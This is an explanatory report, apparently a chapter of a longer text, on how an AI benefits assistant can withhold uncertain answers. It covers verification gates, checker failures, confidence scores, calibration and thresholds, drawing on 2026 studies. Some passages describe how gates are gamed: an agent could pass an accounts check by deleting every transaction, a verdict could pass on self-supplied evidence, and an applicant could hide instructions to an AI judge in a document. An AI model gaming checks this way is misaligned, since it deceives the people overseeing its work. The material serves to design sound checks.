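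AI judges can be too lenient or too strict. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examines 17 solutions on which its AI verifier disagreed with GPT-5.4. The verifier was wrong about 13 of them. It accepted ten that left out an important step, rejected two for reusing an argument without spelling it out again, and misjudged one because the problem was confusingly worded. Disputed cases alone can't give an overall error rate, but these suggest that this verifier was more often too lenient than too strict.

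Using the same model twice adds less protection than it seems to. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed work to another, and scored the results with fixed rules. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where either failed. Giving the second agent a different model reduced this overlap significantly, but using one from another company made no significant further difference. The experiment measured shared failures in general, not judging specifically, but an office that wants a second opinion should still use a different model.

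An office can safely add a judge to an exact check if an answer must pass both. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that adding the judge this way can't increase the number of wrong answers released, because any wrong answer that gets through must have passed the exact check and would have been released without the judge too. This holds however bad the judge is, even if an applicant hides instructions to it in an uploaded document. A bad judge can only add false refusals. If passing *either* check were enough, the judge could release answers that the exact check had stopped.

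### When the checker breaks

The gate needs a third verdict, "could not check", in addition to "passed" and "failed". If the population register is offline, for example, the assistant can't look up anyone's address. With only two verdicts, the gate would have to record a check that never happened as passed or failed.

A failed check and a check that could not run may both leave the mother's residence undetermined. She can respond to a failed check by sending her lease, but if the check could not run, only the office's engineers can repair the connection to the register. The two cases are easy to confuse from the outside. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) notes that a solver that returns nothing because of a numerical defect looks exactly like one that returns nothing because no solution exists.

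Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a simple way to assign the verdicts, based on who is responsible for a file. If a gate can't read a file that an AI agent was supposed to produce, the work has failed and the agent should try again. If it can't read its own reference data, the verdict is "could not check" and the run should stop. The designers list beforehand which files the agent may not change, so the gate can distinguish the two cases. In the benefits office, a blurred scan of a lease would count as "failed", and a damaged table of income limits would count as "could not check". An empty folder would also count as "failed", because the assistant has looked and found no proof.

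Before they adopted this rule, 24 of their checkers returned "could not check" for empty or malformed work, so agents that could have fixed a mistake never got another try. This also removed 84 of 233 deliberately altered test cases from the error rate. Because the removed cases were hard ones, the gates looked better than they were.

The office must also decide whether to release answers when the checker breaks. A gate that *fails closed* withholds them, and one that *fails open* releases them unchecked. On Monday, the office could pay people who live elsewhere if the gate fails open, while nobody who needs an address check gets an answer if it fails closed. Failing closed applies Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default to a broken checker, but people don't always notice the wrongful denials.

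Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Viva La Vida*, describe a gate that failed closed without anyone noticing. They built a system to search for a proof of an open problem about error-correcting codes. Three judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) all had to approve each claimed proof. If a judge crashed or gave an unreadable reply, the system recorded a rejection. Twelve claimed proofs reached the judges over three runs, which together took 186 hours and cost $5,694. For ten of them, the Claude judge returned an error or no readable reply, so those proofs could not have passed even if they were correct. The runs finished normally, and the records looked like unanimous rejections.

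Requiring unanimous approval blocked three claimed solutions that the Gemini judge approved and the GPT judge rejected. A system with Gemini as its only judge would have announced all three. Failing open would have released nothing in these runs, because the GPT judge worked every time and never approved a proof. With a single judge, though, failing open would release answers unchecked whenever that judge failed.

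Xu and colleagues conclude that a system should record a missing judgement separately from a rejection and alert its operators. The benefits office can do this and still fail closed. On Monday, the assistant would hold its answers, record "could not check" and notify the engineers. The mother would read that the address check is down, not that she failed it.

Their system also let rejected material back in through a library that stored useful results for later attempts. The library drew on the judges' criticisms as well as the proofs, and 24 of its 93 results came from criticisms of rejected proofs. One of these corrected a rejected proof's arithmetic, but the library presented it as an established result. About 12% of the library's answers to later queries cited at least one result of this kind. The researchers did not measure whether this did any harm, but it shows that checking a system's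 output doesn't keep rejected material out of its memory.

### Checks that are too easy to pass

A gate can also run without errors and still let bad work through because its test is too easy. Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for this fault in their own catalogue of automated tasks. In each task, an AI agent does the work and a gate decides whether the work is finished.

A *vacuous check* is one that passes when the thing it should check is missing. One task asked an agent to repair a set of accounts that didn't balance. The check required total debits to equal total credits and every transaction to have a category. An agent could pass by deleting all the transactions, since both totals would be zero and no transaction would lack a category. The agent's instructions forbade deleting anything, but the check didn't test for deletions. The revised check has a list of the original transactions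 and requires all of them to be present.

The paper reports 47 vacuous gates in code that had already shipped and passed review. Reviewers tend to miss them because each condition is correct on its own. The benefits office could easily make the same mistake if it accepted "no document contradicts her address" as a reasonable test of residence, since an empty folder would always pass.

A check can also rely on *self-supplied evidence*, which comes from the thing being checked. The paper's software required every passing verdict to include a written reason, but it tested whether the reason was empty by calling a function that belonged to the reason itself. A verdict could therefore pass with a reason that contained no text, as long as the reason's function returned "looks-fine". The repair was to examine the text with the software's own function. A benefits assistant would have the equivalent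 fault if its gate relied on the words "address verified: yes" in the language model's draft. The gate should query the register directly.

After repairing the gates, the researchers tested them by damaging finished work in known ways and counting how many damaged pieces passed. None of the 209 passed, but the researchers had used the same set of alterations to find the faults they repaired, so this result mostly showed that the set could reveal no more faults. When they tried a new kind of alteration on the unchanged gates, 23.3% of the damaged pieces passed.

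The same people wrote the tasks, the gates and the methods for damaging the work, so the figures are weak evidence of how common the faults are elsewhere. The drop in performance on new alterations is more likely to occur elsewhere too. If the benefits office uses its 1,000 test cases to repair its gate, it will need different cases to measure how well the repaired gate works.

### A mathematics system that withholds answers

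Google DeepMind's Aletheia checks its solutions to hard mathematics problems before releasing them. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts, which all work in ordinary mathematical language rather than the formal language Lean. A generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws and a reviser tries to fix them. They repeat this until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a limit on attempts, when it can report that it found no solution. Aletheia answered 29 of 30 olympiad-style problems and scored 98.3% on those 29. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, with an accuracy above 82%.

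In February 2026, the researchers tried Aletheia on FirstProof, a set of ten questions from the unpublished work of professional mathematicians. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report results for two versions built on different base models:

| | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Version B | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Better answer to each problem | 6 | 0 | 4 |

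Both versions had a coverage of 60%. Selective risk was 33% for version A and 17% for version B, but changing a single answer would shift these figures a lot. Version B's right answers include one that only five of seven experts accepted, and its wrong answer came from misreading a technical term in the question. The last row overstates what the gate achieved, because the researchers used their own expertise to choose the better answer.

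The count of four withheld answers mixes failures, where Aletheia reported that it had found no solution, with cases it could not check because it ran out of time. For one of the four, a final check rejected version B's draft as wrong. Experts graded only the released answers, so the number of false refusals is unknown. *ProofCouncil* (2026) separates the categories better for another system's attempt at ten FirstProof problems. Referees judged six answers correct and one partly successful, and rejected two. The system submitted nothing for the tenth problem because the service running its model kept timing out.

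One of version A's wrong answers was a proof with a well-hidden error, which Aletheia's verifier had approved. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a different AI judge on that proof. The judge rejected it in nine of ten runs and missed the error in the other. It also failed to validate version B's sound proof of the same result in three runs. The problem depended on an assumption that specialists take for granted but that does not always hold.

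Feng, Jung and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer answers in return for greater accuracy, because experts have little time to check proofs. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) applies the same preference in its instructions to models, which may answer "proof", "counterexample" or "unresolved". The instructions state that a claimed proof with a gap is far worse than an honest "unresolved".

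### A limit that no checker can remove

Better checkers would let a system withhold fewer answers. But for some kinds of question, no program can withhold only when there is nothing to find. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows this using decades-old results from logic.

Given a fixed list of axioms, some statements about whole numbers, involving both addition and multiplication, can be proved, some can be disproved, and some can be neither. A system may answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know", but it must always reply eventually. Imamura shows that no such program can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, even if it may reply however it likes to the rest. A program that never gives a wrong answer must therefore abstain on some statements that have a proof or a disproof.

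A program that searches for a proof and a disproof of a conclusion at the same time will find either one if it exists. If neither exists, the search never ends, so the program needs a rule for when to stop. Any rule that guarantees a reply will sometimes stop a search that would have succeeded.

The formal argument is about the set of statements to which the system says "yes". If the system worked, a program could compute this set, which would contain every provable statement and no disprovable one. Logicians proved that no program can compute such a set, so they call the provable and disprovable statements *computably inseparable*. Imamura traces an older limit, on systems that may say only yes or no, to the work of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s, which implies that such a system must get some answers wrong. The 2026 note describes the corresponding limit for systems that can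 also abstain.

The result is about the worst case. It gives no estimate of how often a real system will be wrong or abstain, and it doesn't compare ways of choosing when to abstain. It also doesn't apply to every subject. A program can correctly decide every statement in arithmetic with addition alone, though a language model may still get them wrong. The office's eligibility rule is simpler still. It combines a fixed number of facts, so a program can always finish evaluating it. The theorem has no bearing on the mother's wait for an answer, which is due to the missing proof of address in her file.

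## Getting a confidence score that can be trusted

When no exact check can settle a conclusion, the gate relies on a confidence score. A threshold of 0.8 then protects applicants only if answers that score above 0.8 are more reliable than those below it. Engineers can compute a score in at least six ways, which differ in the resources they need and the errors they catch.

### Six kinds of score

The cheapest score comes from the probabilities the model uses to write. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Multiplying them gives 0.36, but longer answers would nearly always get smaller products, so researchers average over the length. The geometric mean here is √0.36 = 0.6. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal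 Abstention for Language Models*, build a guarantee on the error rate on top of such a score. They use *perplexity*, which for an answer of N tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities)

Perplexity equals one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or 1.67 for the two-token answer. A lower value means more confidence. Token probability is a flawed measure of confidence because it depends on wording. A model that could write either "She qualifies" or "Yes, she is eligible" splits the probability between them, so each sentence gets a lower probability than the conclusion they share.

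Asking the model whether its own answer is true avoids some of this. Terven and colleagues' pipeline did so, using a score based on how likely the model was to reply "True". This takes one short extra call, but far more tokens if the model reasons first. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026), the open model gpt-oss-20b typically wrote about 1,100 tokens before judging one of its own programs.

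For stated confidence, the system prompts the model to add a number from 0 to 100 to its answer. For agreement, the system gives the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ.

A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, using answers already graded as right or wrong. Some probes run before the model writes anything, so the system can abstain without generating an answer. A separately trained scorer is a second model that takes the question and answer and returns a confidence score.

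| Score | Extra model calls per answer | What the office needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | None | Token probabilities |
| Model's own estimate | One, a single token long | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | None, only a few more words | Nothing else |
| Agreement among ten samples | Ten, plus comparisons of meaning | Nothing else |
| Probe | None | Internal activations and graded answers |
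| Separately trained scorer | One, to the scorer | Graded answers |

Companies that sell access to their models often hide the token probabilities and activations, so an office that rents a model may have to choose among the model's stated confidence, agreement among answers, and a separate scorer.

### Ten answers in three groups

Counting identical answers is a poor way to measure agreement, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) first group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if, given the question, each implies the other. A language model checks this for each pair.

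Suppose the office asks its assistant ten times when an applicant's payments will start. Six answers mean 1 March, in various wordings. Three mean 14 March, the day she applied, and one means 1 April. The groups hold 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the answers. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

entropy = −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

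The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if each meant something different. Without grouping the answers by meaning, ten different wordings of the same date would also give 2.30.

This version only counts answers. A fuller version weights each answer by its token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed similarly. The grouping can fail when answers differ in how specific they are. For a question about when a broadcaster launched its digital service, some answers gave the year and others the exact day. The method put these in separate groups and treated a correct answer as uncertain.

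### Ranking and calibration

A score ranks well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. It is well calibrated if 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. A score can have either of these properties without the other.

*AUROC*, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Take four answers:

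| Answer | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | Right |
| B | 0.96 | Right |
| C | 0.94 | Wrong |
| D | 0.92 | Wrong |

Both right answers score above both wrong ones, so the AUROC is 1. But the scores average 0.95, and only half the answers are right. The Brier score is 0.43, which is worse than the 0.25 from scoring every answer 0.5. A gate with a threshold of 0.8 would release all four answers, while a threshold of 0.95 would release only the two right ones. No threshold could separate them if every answer scored 0.5, although that score is perfectly calibrated here. Ranking limits what a gate can achieve, and calibrated scores let the office work out where to put the threshold.

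In the office's 1,000 test cases, the assistant's score has an AUROC of about 0.79, counting two answers in the same band as a tie. Semantic entropy averaged the same in 2024, when Farquhar and colleagues tested it on 30 combinations of models and tasks. In those tests, the model's own estimate averaged 0.70, while a probe and entropy without the grouping both averaged 0.69.

Choosing a confidence score by calibration alone can mean picking the least useful one. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three scores on the same 842 questions, using older Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between the score and the share of right answers, taken over bands of similar scores. *Resolution* measures how much the share of right answers differs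 from band to band, so a higher value means the score better separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Score | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error because, after recalibration, it stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%. In nine of the ten question groups it never rose above 0.5, so a gate with a threshold of 0.8 would have released no answers from those groups. Agreement had twice the calibration error and twice the resolution of stated confidence, and the best Brier score of the three. The probe was at some disadvantage because Ghosh and colleagues had trained it to predict whether sampled answers would disagree, not whether the answer was right.

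### Confidence in words

Stated confidence is attractive because it works with any model and takes almost no extra computation, but its quality varies widely, even among strong models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than this baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

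Two models can give the same confidence score but differ in accuracy. Sánchez (2026) tested several models on reading charts in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. Stated confidence averaged about 98 for both GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro, but GPT-5.6-sol got 97% right and Gemini-3.1-Pro got 84%.

The confidence score can also change with the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels such as "fairly confident", and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass earned nothing. The correlations between the three formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. The models stated 90 or more for 13,121 of 15,000 questions, but passed on over a quarter of those. An answer with a 90% chance of being right would earn 0.7 points on average, so the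 numbers and the choices can't both reflect one stable estimate. These small models may be less consistent than current ones, but the office should still test its exact prompt and not change the wording afterwards.

A model's activations can be a better guide to whether its answer is correct than the confidence it states. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a 2026 paper on forecasting models, answers with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right only 70% of the time. A probe on the same model's activations cut the calibration error from 0.093 to 0.044. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a possible reason. Accuracy and stated confidence correspond to almost unrelated directions in the models' activations, with a similarity below 0.04, where 1 means identical.

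### Recalibrating a score

Engineers can often repair poor calibration without touching the model. They collect graded answers that played no part in training the model or the scorer, and fit an S-shaped logistic curve to them:

probability of being right = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

A standard program finds the values of a and b that make the graded outcomes most probable. Suppose the benefits assistant states its confidence and usually states too much. The office fits the curve and gets a = 13.9 and b = −11.8:

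| Stated confidence | After recalibration |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 |

With the threshold at 0.8, the gate now withholds an answer with a stated confidence of 0.90, which it would have released before. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) mentions a simpler method, temperature scaling, which fits one number instead of two.

As long as *a* is positive, a higher raw score always gives a higher recalibrated one, so the order of the answers and the AUROC stay the same. The curve therefore can't help if the assistant gives the same raw score to right and wrong answers. With a useless score, *a* is near zero and every applicant's answer gets nearly the same probability, the assistant's average accuracy. The curve should be fitted to held-out answers because a probe performs better on the answers it was trained on than on new ones,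 and a curve fitted to the training answers would be too optimistic.

### Adding a correctness probe to entropy

Semantic entropy was the strongest score in the 2024 comparison, but a good average ranking doesn't guarantee that a gate can reach a low error rate. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues tested this in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (March 2026), using four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the answer options). Each model answered every question once for grading and ten more times to measure semantic entropy. The researchers used 70% of the questions for training, 15% for setting thresholds and 15% for testing.

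They started with three scores based on entropy: token probability, semantic entropy, and a probe that predicts semantic entropy without the ten samples. To each they added a correctness probe, which reads the model's activations just before it starts to answer and estimates the probability that the answer will be right. They then used logistic regression to combine each pair into one score.

The results for Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA show why entropy can fail. Many questions had an entropy of zero, meaning that all ten samples agreed, but some of those answers were wrong. A threshold on entropy has to release all of them or none. If 200 of the benefits office's answers had an entropy of zero and 30 of those were wrong, even the strictest threshold that released anything would leave an error rate of 15%. The correctness probe gave different scores to the zero-entropy answers on TriviaQA, and often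 gave higher risk scores to the wrong ones.

Which score ranked best on TriviaQA depended on the model. These are the AUROC values:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Phillips and colleagues also measured how closely a gate's error rate matches a chosen target. They chose a target between 5% and 30%, set the threshold to meet it on one set of questions, and checked the error rate on another. On TriviaQA, gates using token probability missed the target by 19 percentage points on average, and adding the probe cut this to 6. For gates using semantic entropy, the probe cut the gap from 8 points to 5.

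The paper concludes that the combination generally helps. Its results support this well for token probability, where adding the probe improved the AUROC in ten of the twelve pairings of model and dataset. Adding the probe to semantic entropy improved the AUROC in five pairings and lowered it in seven. On BioASQ, it also raised the average miss from 11 points to 16, mostly because of Qwen3 4B. Each test used only about 150 questions, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

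On MedicalQA, where the models answered only 17 to 23% of questions correctly, no score worked well, and the gates missed their targets by 20 to 66 points. A confidence score can't make a weak model reliable, and a correctness probe has few right answers to learn from when the model is usually wrong.

The benefits office could check for the same fault in its own test cases by counting the errors among answers where all ten samples agree. If there are few, semantic entropy may be enough. If there are many, the office needs a score that draws on something besides agreement.

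### Errors that every sample repeats

Agreement detects only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose the assistant misreads a weekly wage as a monthly one every time it sees a certain employer's payslip. All ten samples give the same wrong answer, the entropy is zero, and the gate releases the answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover consistent mistakes like this, such as common misconceptions a model picked up in training.

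Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the problem. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all meant the same wrong thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent ones stayed the same or rose slightly. The researchers then tested how well each score separated right answers from each kind of error. These are the AUROC values for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions:

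| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's own estimate | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy did worse than chance on self-consistent errors because these always have an entropy of zero, while some right answers vary a little. The last row adds a probe that reads the activations of a different model as it processes the same answer. This helps because models rarely share these errors. The larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer for only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors.

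Huang (2026) points out in the review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that agreement among one model's samples is also weaker evidence than a reliable outside record. For the mother of two, one lookup in the population register would be better evidence than ten more samples.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, make fewer errors, but their wrong answers to the same problem match more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing anything else. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on hard science questions, for example, the probability rose from 0.65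 to 0.77.

Reasoning also cut the share of problems where most answers were wrong from 37% to 14%. Agreement remained a good confidence score, though slightly less so. For the smaller model on competition mathematics, the AUROC of agreement was 0.95 without reasoning and 0.92 with it.

Token probability changed more as a signal when reasoning was turned on. Althoubi fitted a confidence score that combined six signals and found that, in the smaller model, a higher probability for the final answer raised the score with reasoning off and lowered it with reasoning on. The larger model did not show this reversal. The reversal probably occurred because the reasoning settles the answer before the model writes it, so the probability reflects how strongly the reasoning led to that answer, whether or not it is correct. An office that turns reasoning on should therefore refit its score, even if the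 model is otherwise the same.

Reasoning seems to make a model's stated confidence more reliable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation between stated confidence and accuracy of 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. The two groups also differ in age and training, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

### A change of subject

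If the office extends the assistant from family benefits to housing support, a confidence score that worked on the old cases may not work on the new ones. The scores trained most heavily on graded answers could lose the most reliability.

Campos and colleagues had two models judge whether their own programs were correct, then tested how well different scores predicted whether the judgement was right. They trained probes on competition problems and applied them to practical programming tasks. For comparison, they used the probability of the model's own "Yes" or "No", which needs no graded answers. The values are AUROC:

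| Score | Competition problems | Practical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Probe, gpt-oss-20b | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Own probability, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Own probability, gpt-oss-20b | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Both probes fell to chance. The models' own probabilities held up better but never performed well. Changing the programming language hurt the probes less, lowering their average AUROC from about 0.77 to 0.67. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that probes carried over fairly well to new datasets on the same subject, but not consistently to new subjects. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found the same weakness in separately trained scorers.

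A confidence score can still rank answers well on a new model but be poorly calibrated. Althoubi fitted a combined score on one family of models and applied it to another. In five of six transfers, the AUROC stayed above 0.8. But when a score fitted on Google's Gemma models was applied to the Olmo models, its calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a score fitted on Olmo itself. After that transfer, a confidence threshold of 0.8 would correspond to a quite different level of accuracy.

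Adding more signals from the same model doesn't solve this. Althoubi's combination of six signals slightly beat plain agreement when the test included the dataset used for fitting, but not on the four other datasets. Phillips and colleagues saw gains from combining two signals, but they trained and tested on the same dataset each time. Adding a second model, as Tan and colleagues did, still helped on a new dataset, where it raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.73 to 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B. This gain probably carries over better because a different model provides evidence that the first one lacks.

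Before the assistant starts answering housing questions, the office should have caseworkers grade a few hundred housing cases and compute the AUROC on them. If it is still near 0.79, refitting the logistic curve on those cases will make a score of 0.8 mean what it did before. If it has fallen close to 0.5, no curve can fix the score, and the office needs a different confidence score.

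## Setting the threshold

Once the office has a score it trusts, it must decide how high an answer has to score before an applicant sees it. It can assign a number to the harm a wrong answer would do and calculate the threshold from that. Or it can set the highest error rate it will accept and look for the lowest threshold that meets it.

### Putting a price on a wrong answer

Suppose a right answer earns the office one point, a wrong one loses L points, and withholding earns nothing. If an answer has a probability p of being right, releasing it earns on average

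p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, and so better than withholding, when

p > L / (1 + L)

An office that thinks one wrong answer does as much harm as four right answers do good would set L = 4. The threshold is then 4/5, or 0.8, which is the value the benefits office has been using. The same formula can set penalties in training and benchmarks, but here it only determines when the system answers.

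The 1,000 test cases confirm the result. The last three columns give the total points at each threshold.

| Threshold | Right, released | Wrong, released | L = 1 | L = 4 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 190 | 10 | 180 | 150 | **100** |
| 0.8 | 360 | 40 | 320 | **200** | 0 |
| 0.7 | 510 | 90 | 420 | 150 | −300 |
| 0.5 | 630 | 170 | **460** | −50 | −900 |
| None | 690 | 310 | 380 | −550 | −2,100 |

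When a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good (L = 4), the best threshold is 0.8, and an assistant that always answers does worse than one that never answers. The best threshold falls to 0.5 if the harm equals the good, and rises to 0.9 if the harm is nine times as large.

Withholding 330 right answers at 0.8 looks wasteful, but the assistant also withholds 270 wrong ones, and releasing all 600 would lose 750 points.

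Chow's 1970 rule expresses the same idea in different units. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right one carries none, and rejecting a case carries a fixed penalty c. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) restate the best strategy, which is to answer only if the most likely category has a probability above 1 − c. A rejection penalty of 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.8, the same as L = 4. With L = 4, a right answer scores one point more than no answer and five points more than a wrong one, so c is one-fifth, or 0.2.

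Withholding is not free for the mother of two, who has to wait for her money. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, give a general ratio that covers this:

(cost of rejecting − cost of a right answer) / (cost of a wrong answer − cost of a right answer)

The system should withhold its answer if its chance of error is above this ratio. If withholding loses half a point and L is still 4, the ratio is (0.5 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.3, so the confidence threshold drops to 0.7.

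All these formulas need a true probability, so the office should apply them to the recalibrated score, not the raw one.

### Capping the error rate instead

Many offices could not agree on a value for L. A wrong decision costs a family its rent money, while a withheld one costs staff an afternoon, and these are hard to put on one scale. Franc and colleagues compare three ways of stating the problem:

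- give a price for rejecting a case, as Chow did
- cap the selective risk and answer as many questions as possible
- fix a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible

They prove that all three lead to the same kind of rule, a threshold on each answer's chance of being wrong. In the benefits office, one manager might set L at 4, another might allow at most 10% of released answers to be wrong, and a third might insist on answering at least 40% of questions. All three would set the threshold at 0.8.

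A cap on the error rate applies to the average across all released answers, so some answers can be more likely to be wrong than the cap allows. At a threshold of 0.8, the answers scored between 0.8 and 0.9 are wrong 15% of the time, but the safer answers above 0.9 bring the average down to 10%. A manager who read "at most 10% wrong" as a limit on each answer would set the threshold at 0.9 and withhold 170 correct answers.

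If many cases share the same score, the best rule under a cap may release some of them at random. Suppose the cap is 8% and the assistant can't distinguish between the 200 answers in its second band. It could release the whole top band and 85 answers chosen at random from the second. A benefits office would struggle to justify treating two applicants with identical files differently, so it would probably release none of the 200 and accept the lower coverage.

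The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. The benefits assistant's curve rises from 5% risk at 20% coverage to 31% at full coverage. A useless score would give a flat line at 31%, while a perfect score would keep risk at zero up to 69% coverage because it would rank all 690 right answers first. Researchers often compare scores by the area under this curve, which is the average selective risk across all coverage levels. The area is useful before anyone has chosen a threshold. After that, only one point on the curve matters, and the score with the smaller area may be worse at that point.

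### What 40 wrong answers in 400 can prove

At a threshold of 0.8, 40 of the 400 released answers were wrong. More than 10% could still be wrong next year, because the true rate could be 12% and the office could have drawn a set of cases with fewer errors by chance.

An *upper confidence bound* allows for luck. If the office repeated the whole test many times with fresh cases, a 95% bound would fall below the true error rate at most one time in 20. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use two such bounds. The Hoeffding bound has a simple formula, where n is the number of released answers and δ is the accepted chance of a misleading bound, here 0.05:

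observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The Clopper–Pearson bound takes more computation but is usually tighter. It is the error rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one, such as 40 or fewer wrong in 400, has a probability of exactly 5%.

| Threshold | Wrong | Observed rate | Clopper–Pearson bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 of 400 | 10% | 12.8% | 16.1% |
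| 0.9 | 10 of 200 | 5% | 8.3% | 13.7% |

Using the Clopper–Pearson bound, the office can promise an error rate of at most 10% with a threshold of 0.9, but not with 0.8. More test cases would lower the bound at 0.8 only slowly. With 80 errors in 800 cases, it would still be 11.9%. If the true error rate at 0.8 is exactly 10%, no amount of data will reliably show that it is lower.

Testing several thresholds raises the risk that an unsafe one passes by luck. Dong and Shinnou's proof accounts for this by fixing a list of K thresholds in advance and dividing δ by K. The benefits office has five candidate thresholds, counting "none", so each needs a 99% bound. At 0.9, 10 errors in 200 give a bound of 9.8%, so that threshold just passes.

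In their experiments, they ran a different procedure, which tries every score in the data as a threshold and uses the full δ for each test. They justify this by saying that the error rate changes almost steadily with the threshold. They call the procedure fixed-sequence testing, but that method has to stop at the first failure, whereas their printed algorithm continues and keeps the last threshold that passes. The proof therefore doesn't cover the experiments, although the error rates mostly stayed below their targets.

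The choice of bound affected how many questions the system could answer. With a 10% error target, Qwen2.5-3B answered 62% of a set of common-sense questions using the Clopper–Pearson bound and 50% using Hoeffding. Often, no threshold met a strict target. With a 5% target for the older model Vicuna-13B, Clopper–Pearson found no acceptable threshold in 86 of 100 random splits of the data. In the other 14, the average error rate was 5.5%, above the target. A threshold that passes only on an unusually favourable sample is likely to do worse on new cases.

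If the benefits office only wants the best expected result, it should use its best estimates and choose a threshold of 0.8. If it has promised somebody, such as a regulator, that the error rate will stay under 10%, it needs the threshold of 0.9 that comes from the bound. The system will then give 170 fewer right answers in every 1,000 cases.

### What conformal methods guarantee

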